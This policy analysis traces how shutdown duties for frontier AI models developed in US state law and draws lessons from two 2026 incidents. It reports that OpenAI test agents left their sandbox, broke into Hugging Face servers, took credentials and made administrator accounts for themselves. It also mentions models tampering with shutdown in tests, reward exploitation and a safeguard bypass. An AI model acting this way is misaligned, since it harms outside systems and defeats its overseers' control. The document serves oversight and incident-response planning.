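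The clause seems to have contained a drafting error. Read literally, it treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A hiring vendor might spend $50,000, so the shutdown duty could have excluded its version even on the developer's own servers. The committee's June text had no such cost condition, and supporters described derivatives as including any modified version. A court might have followed that apparent intention, or treated the hosted version as a copy "combined with other software", which the definition also covered.

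SB 1047 would have given developers who release their model's weights openly the same shutdown duty as other developers until release. After that, they would still have needed to be able to stop their own copies, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Nobody would have needed to be able to shut down a downloaded copy that the hiring vendor ran on its own small server, but if someone ran a copy on a large rented cluster, the cluster operator might have needed to be able to shut it down.

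The bill therefore required the least shutdown capability for open-weight models, which are the hardest to recall. It relied instead on precautions before release, requiring developers to test for risks from later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and barring them from releasing the weights if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These duties were more demanding for open developers because they could not correct a mistake by withdrawing the model.

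### The sponsors' case

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. They argued that the most powerful models could endanger the public and that the bill would apply only to companies able to spend $100 million on a single model. The committee agreed, citing the danger of losing control of autonomous systems and noting that developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

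The case for a shutdown duty in particular is that a company can't count on being able to build the necessary controls during an emergency. Building them beforehand should cost little compared with a $100 million training run. A developer that couldn't stop its own model would have struggled to manage any of the other risks in the bill.

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 over its possible effect on innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. In its July letter, Anthropic requested many changes to the bill, but not the removal of the developer's shutdown duty. On 21 August, after legislators had adopted some of its suggestions, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Its remaining concerns included injunctions before any harm had occurred and the checks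 on cloud customers. This is reasonable evidence that a developer serving its own models could accept the shutdown duty, but not much evidence about the burden on a company that releases weights.

OpenAI's opposition was more general. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any specific provision and had argued for federal action instead, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, which summarises a press release. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that two former employees accused OpenAI of opposing requirements it mostly claimed to follow voluntarily. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position.

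### The objections about open models

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* made the central technical objection: developers lose control of an open model once someone else downloads it, so they cannot shut down every derivative. This objection was correct and close to decisive against the bill's early text, under which a developer that could not obtain the safety exemption would have had to keep its weights private or promise a shutdown it could not carry out. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, a coalition predicted that the bill would gradually phase out open models near the frontier, along with some of the safety research that depends on access to weights.

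Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford University's Human-Centered AI Institute, argued that companies would avoid building on another firm's model if its developer could shut it down, according to the Carnegie Endowment's (2024) summary. Wiener pointed to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and to the amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". That limit answers Li's objection for downloaded copies, which the developer had no duty to disable. The objection still applies to hosted models, but their users already depend on a company that can withdraw the service.

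Opposition continued after the amendments. The AI Alliance later maintained that the bill unduly burdened open development and would limit start-ups' access to advanced models. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still saw substantial problems. By then, the better argument against the bill concerned liability, not shutdown. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted to hold the user who intended harm responsible, because a developer could not foresee or block every misuse. Anthropic answered that a model, unlike a laptop, can be trained to refuse destructive requests. That answer is weaker for open weights, because someone who downloads a model can retrain it to comply.

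Press coverage often missed these limits. Michigan Public (2024) reported that companies would have to enable a "kill switch" in case their systems were misused or "went rogue", without mentioning that the duty covered only models they controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) more accurately described a duty to turn off models that companies "directly control".

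### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave reasons that apply to the bill as a whole. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing and that could keep pace with the technology.

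Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might need its own approach if Congress failed to act. In his veto message, he did not criticize the shutdown clause or mention open weights; Li, the AI Alliance and others raised those objections. He did warn in the message about curtailing innovation, but his remark that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry" came from a conference earlier that month, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

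Newsom's point about size is partly right. Starting in 2027, state officials could have changed the computing thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, so a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the bill. That is a better argument for covering more models than for exempting the largest. Newsom later signed SB 53, which kept the same computing threshold.

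The point about use is less persuasive for shutdown. If a model is copying itself to outside servers, the developer needs to be able to stop it, whether customers were using it to diagnose patients or write birthday messages.

After the veto, Newsom announced that he would work with Li and other experts on guardrails for powerful models. KQED noted that Li had opposed the bill. Her appointment makes it plausible that the objections about open models influenced him, but it is not evidence that the shutdown duty caused the veto. When Wiener returned with SB 53 in 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed only that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, without requiring them to have that ability.

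## 2025 and 2026: state laws that require disclosure and outside audits

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety work, that independent experts test models, and that the law protect employees who report dangers. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that broadly follow this approach. Each requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Illinois will also require an annual independent audit. The report did not recommend requiring developers to be able to shut a model down, and none of the three laws requires it.

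### How the shutdown duty disappeared

According to CSIS, the experts saw transparency as a way to advance frontier safety research. That partly answered Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 did not rest on enough evidence. Disclosure can help legislators decide which further rules to adopt. It is less useful in an emergency, because a developer can publish everything it knows about a model and still have no quick way to shut it down.

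The final text of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) omits even the requirement to disclose shutdown capability that an Assembly committee had proposed. CSIS finds little support for shutdown requirements among the companies and other groups that advised legislators, and says the negotiators of the European Union's AI Act never seriously considered such requirements.

Other demanding provisions were dropped. SB 53 gained a requirement for an outside evaluator in July 2025 but lost it before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition, along with its whistleblower protections. An earlier New York State Senate text of RAISE also required developers to write their safety protocols in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developers had followed them, much as SB 1047 would have.

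Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the amended text. Illinois then copied most of that wording into SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

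### What the three laws require

All three laws use the compute and revenue thresholds described earlier. CSIS reports that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models above the compute threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so the laws probably cover more developers than these two.

A large developer's framework must address ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it responds to incidents. Before or at each release, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. Normally every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

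| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
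| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |

CSIS gives the Illinois reporting deadline as 15 days, but the text that the legislature sent to the governor says 72 hours.

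Suppose a developer's staff establish at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, that a model has been deceiving them to evade monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer must report this to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by 16 March. It could lawfully keep the model running throughout, unless its own framework required it to stop the model.

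The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large". SB 1047's penalties could have been far higher, but they depended on harm or an imminent threat, whereas developers can be penalized under the newer laws just for a missing document. In all three states the main penalty clause applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

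California and Illinois also bar their cities from making their own rules on frontier safety, so Chicago could not pass a local law on it as New York City did for hiring tools.

### The clauses that come closest to a shutdown duty

Several clauses in these laws bear on stopping a model. None directly creates a duty to be able to do it.

| Subject of the clause | What a large developer must do | Must it be able to stop a model? |
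|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Describe how it applies them when it finds a catastrophic risk | No, it can choose other safeguards |
| Decision to release | Describe how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively itself | No, and it can go ahead after the review |
| Incident response | Describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Not expressly |
| Internal use | Describe how it manages risks such as a model getting around oversight | Not expressly |
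| Loss of control | Report it if it causes death or injury | No |
| The developer's own framework | Comply with it | Only if the framework promises this |
| Registration, in New York and Illinois | File a statement before developing or operating a model in the state | No |

The incident-response clause is the most natural place for a shutdown plan, since a company would seem to need some way to stop a model that had escaped its control. But California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" incident response. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" incident response, which gives the state a better argument against a framework that doesn't mention stopping a model. Even there, a developer could instead describe a process in which senior staff meet, investigate and decide what to do.

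All three laws define catastrophic risk to include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server and the developer deletes the copy before anyone is hurt. The developer would have to report this if it involved dangerous deception like that in the example above, but might not have to if the model had simply exploited a misconfigured server. The earlier RAISE text also covered some autonomous behaviour that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, even if no one was injured.

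The registration clauses are weaker than they look. They forbid a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, so an unregistered company would in principle have to stop. The statement covers matters such as ownership, office addresses and contact details. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees, and neither law gives the agency an express power to switch the model off.

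New York's Department of Financial Services could add to these duties. The RAISE Act lets a new office in the department write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, including what developers must report after an incident. The office could plausibly ask a developer whether it stopped the model and how long that took. A rule forcing developers to build a shutdown control would be much harder to justify, because the office's power concerns reporting and publication.

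### Developers' promises to halt

A developer's duty to comply with its own framework has the most force, because it can turn a voluntary promise into a legal obligation. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, leading AI companies (20, by CSIS's count) made a general promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The commitments are not legally binding, but if a large developer writes the same promise into the framework it publishes under SB 53 and then breaks it, California's attorney general can seek a penalty.

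How much that adds depends on the framework's wording. A framework might commit the company to "restrict or withdraw models where appropriate". The attorney general would struggle to prove a breach, since the company could say that withdrawal had not seemed appropriate. Another might commit the company to cut off all outside access within four hours of confirming that a model had copied its weights to an external server. Compliance with that commitment is easy to check, so the company risks a fine that a competitor with vaguer wording avoids. SB 1047 tried to address this by requiring objective conditions for a shutdown. The newer laws have no equivalent, so a cautious company's lawyers have a reason to remove the specific commitment, even though it is more useful than the vague one.

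A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a literal reading, a company that had committed to halt training could drop that commitment on 1 June, continue the training run on 2 June and tell the public on 30 June. Employees, customers and journalists would at least be able to see from the justification that the company had dropped the commitment.

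Developers also cannot make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company would violate that rule if it advertised that it could shut down a model within an hour, knowing that it had never built the controls to do so. It would be safer saying nothing about shutdown, because the rule does not require developers to claim that capability.

Outside assessments give some reason to doubt that companies' voluntary promises are enough. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. It also cites a tracker of the Seoul commitments that gave Anthropic a B-minus and other leading developers a C or worse. Both measure safety practices broadly, so neither shows whether any company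 could or would stop a model.

### Illinois's independent audit

Illinois does the most to check what companies publish. It requires an annual audit in which neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, a stricter standard than New York City sets for auditors of hiring tools.

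The auditor can see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. In the final report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The first audit need not begin on January 1, 2028, so the public might not see a report until 2029.

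The Illinois audit checks compliance, whereas California's experts had proposed that independent specialists test the models themselves for weaknesses. If a company's framework promises to cut off access within four hours, an Illinois auditor can ask for records of drills, check who has the necessary permissions and report if the company has never tried it. Without such a promise, the auditor can assess the company's controls but has no statutory basis for insisting on a shutdown procedure.

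State officials may also see less than the auditor does. The developer sends a redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and can also redact the version it provides on request. The law permits redactions only when necessary for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, but the developer initially decides what qualifies.

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a New York bill in May 2026 that would address that weakness (New York State Senate, 2026). It would add an annual outside review to the RAISE Act and let officials inspect the unredacted report. The reviewer would check whether the developer's redactions were justified and whether its public statements matched the findings. The reviewer, rather than the developer, would publish the summary. Starting in 2029, developers could use only state-accredited reviewers.

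Lawyers disagree about how much Illinois has complicated compliance for developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as adding to a patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees the three laws as a de facto national standard. The second description fits the text better, because a developer can write one framework for all three states, report every incident on the 72-hour schedule, and treat the audit as an addition. Developers seem able to accept this, since OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to the Daily Herald. Their support is weaker evidence about the burden on a company that has only just crossed the revenue threshold.

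### California's rules for auditors

California does not require frontier developers to get an audit, but in September 2026 it enacted two laws about auditors. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", which must show that they can assess the risks of an AI system. AB 1405 creates a register that AI auditors must join.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating organisations and the procedures for withdrawing a designation. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as the country's first framework for independent safety assessments. The designation system is the first of its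 kind in the country, but the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any company to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit.

The incentive to hire an auditor comes from litigation. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the defendant's audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. California's employment rules treat bias testing in a similar way. A developer might therefore pay for an audit to protect itself in future lawsuits, particularly if its competitors do the same.

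From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the definition as an audit of internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system or model "that are necessary for compliance with state law". The definition contains no reference to safety or bias and no compute threshold.

It therefore reaches at least some bias auditors. Suppose the hospital group from the earlier example operates in California and hires a firm to check whether its procedures for using the hiring tool comply with the state's discrimination rules. That firm would very probably have to register. A firm that only calculated impact ratios could argue that it had measured outcomes without assessing any internal control, and that the testing is not "necessary" for compliance because California does not require it. An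 audit done only to satisfy New York City's law would also seem to fall outside the definition, because that law is not a California requirement.

The history of the bill supports a broad reading. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covered only audits that a state statute required an independent auditor to perform. Neither SB 53 nor the employment rules require an independent audit, so that version would have excluded most of the audits discussed here. Legislators replaced it with wording based on the purpose of the audit. The Government Operations Agency can write regulations, which would help auditors if they settled the question about impact ratios before 2029.

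For bias audits, the new duties would fix some of the weaknesses seen in New York City. A registered auditor must state the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the data or access it had, so it could not omit thousands of applicants of unknown race without saying so. Auditors cannot review their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. They must keep the supporting documents for ten years. Accountants can meet many of these requirements by following their profession's standards.

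To register, auditors must describe their methods and list any qualifications, but they do not have to pass an examination, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse them. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor, but that depends on someone noticing a bad audit, and AB 1405 does not require the client to publish the report.

### Enforcement and cost

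SB 53 is the only one of the three frontier laws in force in December 2026, and no penalty under it appears to have become public. The lack of public penalties is weak evidence of compliance, because incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from California's public records law, and outsiders therefore cannot compare what a company told the state with what happened. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Equivalent reports begin in New York in 2028 and in Illinois in 2029.

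There is also little public evidence on what the laws cost developers. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so their extra expense is mostly for deadlines, records and legal review. Once all three laws apply, a developer on the default schedule will make twelve internal-use filings a year, four for each state, though the same summary could serve all three. Someone must be reachable every day, including weekends, to meet the 24-hour deadline. In California and Illinois, a large developer must also run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and normally share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter.

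New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, but neither state's law sets the amount.

The only official cost estimate is for the register of auditors. California's Government Operations Agency expected AB 1405 to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate was for a July 2025 version of the bill, and the final law may cost less. Registration fees can be set high enough to recover the cost. If 50 auditors registered and fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could absorb that, but a small firm that audits hiring tools would have to raise its prices sharply or leave the California market.

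## June and July 2026: what it takes to stop a deployed frontier model

None of the three state laws on frontier models requires a developer to be able to shut a model down, so no state regulator has had to decide what counts as an adequate shutdown capability. Two events in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence of what a shutdown takes in practice. In June, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models from every customer within five hours of receiving a federal order. In July, OpenAI discovered that models it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. After the alert, OpenAI took ten days to shut down the last version it found of the model family mainly responsible.

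### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the public and included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of approved organisations could use it, to defend software against attack.

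On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts differ on how long Anthropic had to respond. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to act. Politico reported, according to Digital Today, that officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal within 24 hours and needed about 75 minutes to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by phone. The accounts may describe different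 stages of the same negotiation.

The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an export-control measure that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's other models stayed online.

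American customers could lawfully have kept using both models. But the directive took effect immediately, and although Anthropic could switch off a whole model quickly, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Building that finer control would be difficult. In the hospital example, the frontier developer sees requests from the hiring vendor's account but can't tell which recruiter sent each one, let alone the recruiter's citizenship. The vendor or the hospital group would have to check citizenship and tell the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises both developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. The drawback is that companies would hold sensitive information about millions of people in case a similar order arrives.

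### The dispute over the evidence and the staged return

Anthropic argued that the reported technique was narrow and exposed nothing dangerous. It later tested eight other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Officials blamed the company's attitude and told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity (*They screwed us*, 2026).

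Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, but its claim about the other models is specific enough for outsiders to test. The government's case is much harder to assess because, as Perez notes, the government has not published the directive, stated its legal basis, or disclosed the national-security finding behind it.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Most users were without Fable for more than 18 days, longer than the two weeks given in the title of Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for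 developers who had built on the model.

Fable returned with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Federal researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the original version had to go offline. The government may have wanted this specific technique blocked, however strong the safeguards were overall.

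### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July incident involved two models that OpenAI was testing internally. The company had deliberately reduced their safeguards to measure how well they could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Running as agents, the models left their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July.

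The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model.

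Hugging Face could stop the intrusion only on its own systems. On 19 July, six days after the last activity there, agents in the same kind of test were gaining unauthorised access to OpenAI's internal infrastructure. Only someone who controls the model or the machines it runs on can stop an agent from trying to break in elsewhere.

OpenAI's technical report gives an unusually detailed record of how a developer stops its own model:

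| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Investigated an alert about agents in an earlier test run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Took a compromised internal service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 19 July | Received a new alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the active test runs at 17:37 |
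| 20 July | Blocked the test from running at all and linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 23 July | Reported that all work using the research model's family had stopped, and locked the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company calling the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident".

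OpenAI took about five and a half hours from the alert to the first stop, only slightly longer than Anthropic took to remove Fable. Anthropic had a somewhat easier task because it knew which models it had to withdraw, whereas OpenAI first had to work out what was happening. OpenAI's longer delay came afterwards. Its earlier sweep missed a version that turned up on 29 July, probably because that version had little traffic. Under SB 1047, a court might have had to decide whether ten days counted as "promptly".

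### The places where a stop has to act

Perez lists six points at which someone can halt an AI agent, from the model itself down to the electricity supply, and finds that none is enough alone. Dividing the problem by who has to act is more useful for a frontier developer. The table covers eight places, and the entries on cloud partners and customers' versions depend heavily on the contracts involved.

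| Place | Who holds the control | What a stop leaves running | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | The developer, and the operator of any rented cluster | Finished models and saved copies from earlier in training | The training run and any work since the last saved copy |
| The developer's servers | The developer | Copies on other companies' servers, and tasks that agents have already started | Every product that calls the model there |
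| Cloud partners | The cloud company, the developer or both | The developer's own service and other clouds | Products bought through that cloud |
| Account access | The developer, or a vendor for its own users | The model for everyone else | Harmless uses on the same account |
| Customers' fine-tuned versions | Whoever hosts the version | The original model and versions hosted elsewhere | Tools built around the customised version |
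| Running agents with credentials | The deployer, and the services the agent can log in to | The model, and the effects of completed actions | Half-finished tasks |
| Internal use | The developer | The public service | Research, coding and perhaps security monitoring |
| Copied weights | Whoever has the copy, or the owner of the servers it runs on | Any copy that nobody has found | Legitimate work by people who use the copy |

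Training is the easiest to stop, because the developer normally knows which jobs are running and few outsiders depend on them. Developers have done it voluntarily. Perez cites Anthropic's disclosure that in February 2026 it rolled back the training of an earlier Mythos model after finding that the model had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it. But stopping a job does not delete the copies of the model saved during training. Any of these copies can be run as a separate model, so a developer needs a list of them and of every model derived from them.

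Withdrawing a model from the developer's servers does not automatically withdraw it from a partner's cloud. Fable's return shows that the two are separate, because Anthropic had to re-enable each one. If the cloud company runs the model itself, the developer needs a contract that names someone to call at any hour and sets a deadline for that company to act. Perez found no law that requires companies sharing a deployment to help one another stop it. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on technical access, but the purpose of that agreement is compliance with the act's other rules.

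Blocking an account is the most selective method, but it may also cut off customers who aren't misusing the model. If the developer suspends the hiring vendor because of one customer's misuse, the hospital group's recruitment stops too. A developer can avoid this by asking vendors to attach a separate identifier to each of their customers, so that it can block one without affecting the rest. The identifier can be a random number, so the developer doesn't need to learn who the customer is.

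Fine-tuned versions are easy to miss when shutting down a model. If the hiring vendor's version runs on the developer's servers under its own name, an engineer who disables the original model by name might leave the vendor's version running. OpenAI had to deal with derivatives separately from the research model. A register linking each derivative to its parent would let the developer stop every version it hosts with a single command. If a version runs on the vendor's own servers, the developer can only invoke the licence and ask the vendor to stop.

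### Agents, internal use and copies

A language model acts on the world only through a program that carries out its requests. When a model outputs a request to send an email, the program with access to the email account sends it. Perez points out that defenders can reliably intervene at this step, because revoking the account's password or key stops the email whatever the model outputs.

Shutting down a model does not always stop the actions it has started. Suppose the hospital group uses an agent to email rejected applicants, and the agent has queued 300 messages when the developer shuts the model down. The mail server will still send them. The agent's program may also retry unfinished tasks, or switch to another company's model if configured to do so. To stop the messages, the hospital group has to suspend the email account or clear the queue, and it cannot recall emails already sent.

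Revoking the credentials that staff gave an agent may not be enough to stop it. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created for themselves. Some models have also interfered with shutdown mechanisms in controlled tests, so shutdown controls need to be where the agent cannot alter them.

Developers need a separate way to shut off internal use of a model. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion had no public customers, so cutting off public access would not have stopped it. Stopping internal use can also disrupt the developer's own work. OpenAI accepted slower research while it tightened its infrastructure, and a company that uses a model to write code or watch for intruders would lose that help when it needed it most.

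Copied weights are the hardest case. A developer has no more control over a stolen copy than over open weights that strangers have downloaded. The remaining controls lie with server owners and chipmakers. Researchers have proposed chips that would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. Perez found no law in force that requires such chips, and introducing them would not affect chips already in use. It would also give whoever issues the renewals great power over ordinary computing.

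### Who decides, and how quickly

To stop a deployed model, someone has to notice a problem, judge how serious it is, order the stop, carry it out and confirm that it worked. OpenAI's detection system raised an alert on 27 June, three weeks before the company stopped the tests. Responders connected the alert to a cybersecurity evaluation and to agents passing messages to one another, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The leaders in charge of incident response did not learn how significant the messages were. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

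That judgement was understandable, because agents in a test of hacking ability will naturally set off alarms. It also suggests that the engineer on call should be able to pause an internal test without permission, since a pause disrupts little, and that continuing after an alert should require a more senior person's approval. Cutting off a public model is much more disruptive and should normally need an executive's approval, with named deputies who can act if the executive does not answer. OpenAI's plan moves in this direction and will define which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part, and who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

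The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a weekend, and Anthropic received its directive on a Friday evening. After the intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. A developer needs the same cover for the people who can authorise a shutdown and the engineers who can carry it out, including those at its cloud partners.

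A company must also be able to tell a real order from a fake one. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. People can fall for the same trick, and someone impersonating a federal official might get a competitor's model taken offline for an afternoon. Staff should therefore call back on a number they already have, and a second person should confirm any order that affects the public service.

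### Drills

Developers can only estimate how long a shutdown will take until they try one. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, an internal policy that Perez reviewed, requires development teams to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and to estimate how long each change would take to reach every endpoint.

A useful drill would withdraw a real but little-used model without warning staff of the time, ideally on a weekend. The company would record when the model stopped responding in each of the eight places listed in the table, rather than when the order went out. A separate team would then search for surviving copies, including forgotten versions. OpenAI's experience on 29 July suggests that this search is the step most likely to fail.

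The company should also rehearse carrying out narrower orders, such as cutting off one country or one customer. Anthropic's only fast way to obey a limited directive was to withdraw the models completely. An earlier drill could have exposed this problem, though it would not have given Anthropic a way to verify nationality.

Responders need tools that still work while a model is being shut down. When Hugging Face sent its attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours a job it says would usually take days. A developer shutting down its best model would face a similar problem if its security team relied on that model.

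### What evidence to keep

Stopping a system can destroy the evidence of what it did. Cutting the power may corrupt logs, and rebuilding an infected machine erases what was on it. Responders should copy the storage first if it is safe to wait. They also need the prompts, the agents' outputs and tool requests, the exact model version, the settings of the test, and a record of who decided what and when.

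The two companies' investigations show why preserving records is worth the effort. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had saved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, which helped establish that both companies were investigating the same incident.

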